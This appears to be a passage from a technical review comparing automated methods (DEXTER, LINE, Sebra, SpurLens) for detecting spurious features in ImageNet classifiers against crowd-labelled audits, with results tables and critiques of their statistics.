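Two newer methods name each feature, which the crowd labels don't do, and use Salient ImageNet as a test. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) starts from a sentence with a gap, such as "a picture of a ___". A language model fills the gap, an image generator draws the result, and the classifier processes the picture. DEXTER then adjusts the language model's input to raise the activation of the chosen feature or class, and repeats the cycle up to several thousand times. DEXTER needs the classifier but none of its training images.

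The test used all 15 classes with five spurious features and 15 randomly chosen classes with five core features. The researchers generated 100 pictures per class from each prompt and counted how many the robust ResNet-50 assigned to that class. They compared DEXTER's prompts with the class name alone, a description by ChatGPT, and captions from an earlier method, DiffExplainer.

| Prompt | Classes with only spurious features | Classes with only core features |
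|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.1% | 86.4% |
| ChatGPT description | 41.2% | 78.5% |
| DiffExplainer caption | 33.2% | 47.7% |
| DEXTER | 63.0% | 87.9% |

When the image prompt contains only the class name, the network recognizes the core classes twice as often as the spurious ones. Adding DEXTER's words raises recognition by 20 points for the spurious classes and hardly at all for the core ones. This fits with the crowd labels being right and the network needing the surroundings to recognize a snorkel. But the image generator may also be worse at drawing pucks and space bars than lions and cellos, which could contribute to the difference. Scores varied widely within each group of 15 classes, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

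DEXTER also has a language model write a report on each class. To check these reports, Carnemolla and colleagues extracted the most important visual cue from each and added it to the class name in the prompt. The average over the 30 classes rose from 64.7 to 81.1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 25 points for the gain. The share rose from 0 to 79 percent for "puck" but fell by 17 points for "rifle", where the cue was "individuals in dark clothing". The test shows that most cues make the network more likely to predict the class, but not that they are spurious, because mentioning ice may also help the generator draw a recognizable puck.

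Each report ends with a verdict on whether the class is biased. "Baseball player" was judged biased in all four networks compared, and "jeep" in an ordinary ResNet-50 but not in the robust one. Carnemolla and colleagues don't appear to report how often the verdicts match the crowd labels, which would be the most direct test of whether a program can replace the vote. They did pay 100 Mechanical Turk workers to compare the generated pictures with Salient ImageNet's heatmaps. The workers found some similarity more often for DEXTER's pictures than for DiffExplainer's.

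*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) finds a name for a feature by trial and error, and needs only the feature's activation values. A language model proposes a new concept based on a list of earlier concepts and their scores. An image generator then makes five pictures of the new concept, and the feature's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds and a final summary, the highest-scoring concept becomes the feature's name.

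Its test on Salient ImageNet covers 30 features from six classes and gives no overall score for the names. The table shows some of the names the two methods produced.

| Class | Crowd label | DEXTER | LINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep | Core | Truck | European fire salamander |
| Daisy | Core | Daisy | Daisy |
| Rifle | Core | Rifle | Grand piano |
| Patio | Spurious | Window | iPod |
| Swimming cap | Spurious | Population | Graduation attire |
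| Seat belt | Spurious | Railway | Car mirror |

The researchers see strong agreement between the methods in the three core classes. That seems generous, since the names are identical for only 2 of the 15 core features and none of the 15 spurious ones. A reader couldn't tell from the word "population" whether a feature of the class "swimming cap" is part of the cap.

The names may be odd because LINE searches for whatever activates a feature most, in any kind of picture. A feature that contributes to "jeep" may respond even more strongly to a salamander, but we can't infer much from that about what it responds to in photographs of jeeps. The audits avoided this problem by labeling class-feature pairs.

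LINE's numerical results come from a different benchmark, which tests whether a neuron responds more strongly to pictures generated from its name than to other images. Over 100 neurons in each of six settings, LINE had an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the best earlier method. That test favors methods that also search with generated pictures, so Zaigrajew and colleagues added a test with real photographs, in which a vision-language model rates how well each image fits the name. The correlation between these ratings and the neuron's activation was only about 0.05 for LINE, which was still the highest of the methods compared. Judged by these ratings, the names predict very little of what a neuron does over a whole dataset.

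Human interpretation is still the usual reference for naming features. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people annotated about 6,600 features from three transformers by hand. The paper calls human interpretation the gold standard and argues that automatic methods depend on fixed vocabularies and miss subtle concepts. The first objection applies less to LINE, because a quarter of its final names were not in its starting vocabulary.

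### Ranking images by how soon a network learns them

Spuriosity rankings rely on features that people have labeled spurious. *Sebra* (Kappiyath, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) ranks images without using any features, on the assumption that a network learns an image sooner the more spurious cues it contains. If most otters are in water and most marmots are on grass, a network will classify swimming otters correctly before otters on land.

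Ordinary training follows this order poorly, because a cue that the network has already learned interferes with learning the next one. Sebra therefore changes the training in each pass through the data:

1. It removes every image whose correct class already has a probability above a fixed threshold. Removed images never return.
2. It gives each remaining image the weight $u = p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class and $\beta$ is a constant, and trains the network with these weights. With $\beta = 0.5$, an image with $p = 0.8$ gets a weight of 0.64 and one with $p = 0.2$ gets 0.04, so the network finishes the easier images first.
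3. It adds the removed images to the ranking, with the highest weights first.

Once the images of swimming otters are gone, water no longer helps reduce the error, and the network starts using the next easiest cue. Images that the network must classify by the animal itself come last.

The researchers tested this on two datasets with two known cues each. UrbanCars pairs types of car with backgrounds and with other objects, and CelebA here pairs smiling with age and gender. The correct order puts images with both usual cues first, then those with only the stronger cue, then those with only the weaker one, and finally those with neither. Kendall's tau measures how closely two orders agree. It is 1 when they match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

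| Ranking | UrbanCars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Order of learning in ordinary training | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Spuriosity ranking with human labels | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Sebra | 0.85 | 0.69 |

Most of the improvement comes from removing learned images, since Sebra reaches 0.79 on UrbanCars without the weights. Kappiyath and colleagues suggest that the human-labeled ranking does worse because different neurons detect different elements of a background, such as sky, ground and lighting, so five features per class miss some of them.

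The comparison may exaggerate the difference. The correct order has only four groups, and this version of Kendall's tau penalizes a ranking that separates images within a group. If 100 images were split into groups of 90, 5, 4 and 1, in that order, a ranking without ties could not score above 0.43, even if it put the groups in perfect order. The scores therefore depend on how finely each method ranked the images, which the researchers don't appear to report.

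No such test exists for ImageNet, where the correct order is unknown. The researchers used Sebra's ranking there only to train a less biased classifier. This reduced the gap on ImageNet-9, the benchmark with swapped backgrounds, from 5.5 to 3.2 points, while ordinary accuracy fell from 76.1 to 74.9 percent. The central assumption is also riskier on ImageNet. A blurry otter in water may be harder to learn than a sharp one on a lawn, and a mislabeled image will end up near the bottom whatever its background. The ranking also doesn't identify the cue it follows, so a person has to look at the images at both ends and guess.

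### Asking a language model for likely cues

In SpurLens, Hosseini and colleagues start with named cues. For each class, they use GPT-4 to list 32 objects or background elements that often appear with it. They then use further GPT-4 queries to remove parts of the object, such as a laptop's screen, and things that are hard to detect, such as sunlight. They thus use GPT-4 instead of crowd workers to decide which cues are parts of the object, but without giving it any images.

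For each remaining cue, the researchers then run an object detector on the photographs and rank them by the detector's confidence. They ask a multimodal model, using three phrasings of the question, whether the object is present in the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-ranked photographs, and calculate the difference in accuracy between the two groups. They keep the cue with the largest gap. People who checked a sample of the detector's ImageNet results agreed with 90 percent of them.

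The table shows the results for the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet. All the photographs contain the object.

| Model | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without cue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 98.4 | 91.7 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 97.0 | 83.3 | 13.8 |
| Llama-3.2 | 90.6 | 72.9 | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 93.0 | 77.3 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7 | 83.8 | 11.9 |

These models were not trained as ImageNet classifiers, and they can answer "no" instead of having to pick a class. Context still affects them, including Qwen3.5, from 2026. All five are fairly small, and the gaps may differ in the largest models. The 100 classes also have unusually strong cues, so the average gap over all of ImageNet is probably smaller.

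Keeping only the largest gap inflates the figures. If a model is right 95 percent of the time with or without any cue, the standard error of the accuracy gap between two sets of 50 photographs is about 4.4 points, and the largest of 20 independent gaps would average about 8 points by chance. Qwen2-VL's 6.7 points are therefore weak evidence by themselves. However, Hosseini and colleagues report that the gaps are significantly larger than those from a random baseline, and they advise against using the figures to compare models.

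This objection applies less to false positives, because they are rare without the cue. GPT-4o-mini falsely reported an object in 5.2 percent of photographs with the strongest cue and 0.2 percent of those without it. For Qwen3.5, the figures were 18.8 and 1.9 percent.

Warning the models did not help much. When the researchers told Qwen2-VL the strongest cue for each class of Hard ImageNet, its gap rose from 6.2 to 8.1 points. They also trained simple classifiers on the output of an image encoder, without the language model, and found an average gap of about 6 points, so some of the reliance on context arises before any language is involved.

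Unlike the audits, SpurLens can find only cues proposed in advance, in this case by a language model. Proposing 32 per class now takes little effort, but a list of likely objects may still leave out a watermark or an odd texture that only a network would detect.

### What people still decide

Automatic methods would remove vote noise, such as the inconsistent labels for the nearly identical features of "groom", but would not necessarily make fewer errors. A program that misinterprets "plate" mislabels every feature of the class in the same way, and running it five times does not correct the error.

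Crowd labels are an imperfect standard for checking a program because some of them are wrong. Suppose each worker was right 87 percent of the time, so that 80 of the 630 spurious labels are mistaken and 10 spurious pairs are labeled core. A perfect program would then disagree with the crowd on 90 of the 5,000 pairs. It would agree with the crowd 98 percent of the time overall but would seem to miss 13 percent of the spurious features. A program that copied the workers' mistakes would score higher. A better reference would be a smaller set of pairs that several experts have examined closely.

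Both audits were cheap, and DEXTER needs about ten minutes of computing per class, or 167 hours for all of ImageNet, so cost is not a strong reason to automate audits of that size. Automation would save more on a larger audit. Having five workers judge all 2,048 features for all 1,000 classes would cost about $1 million, and the work would have to be repeated for every new network.

Wang and colleagues' main reason for keeping people involved is that someone has to decide which cues a model should ignore. Part of that decision depends on the class, and a program with good object outlines could probably handle it. The rest depends on what the classifier is for. Using water to recognize a distant otter may help someone sorting holiday photographs, but a biologist counting otters that cross roads needs a classifier that works without water. The network and its features could be the same in both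 cases, so the person who will use the classifier has to decide.
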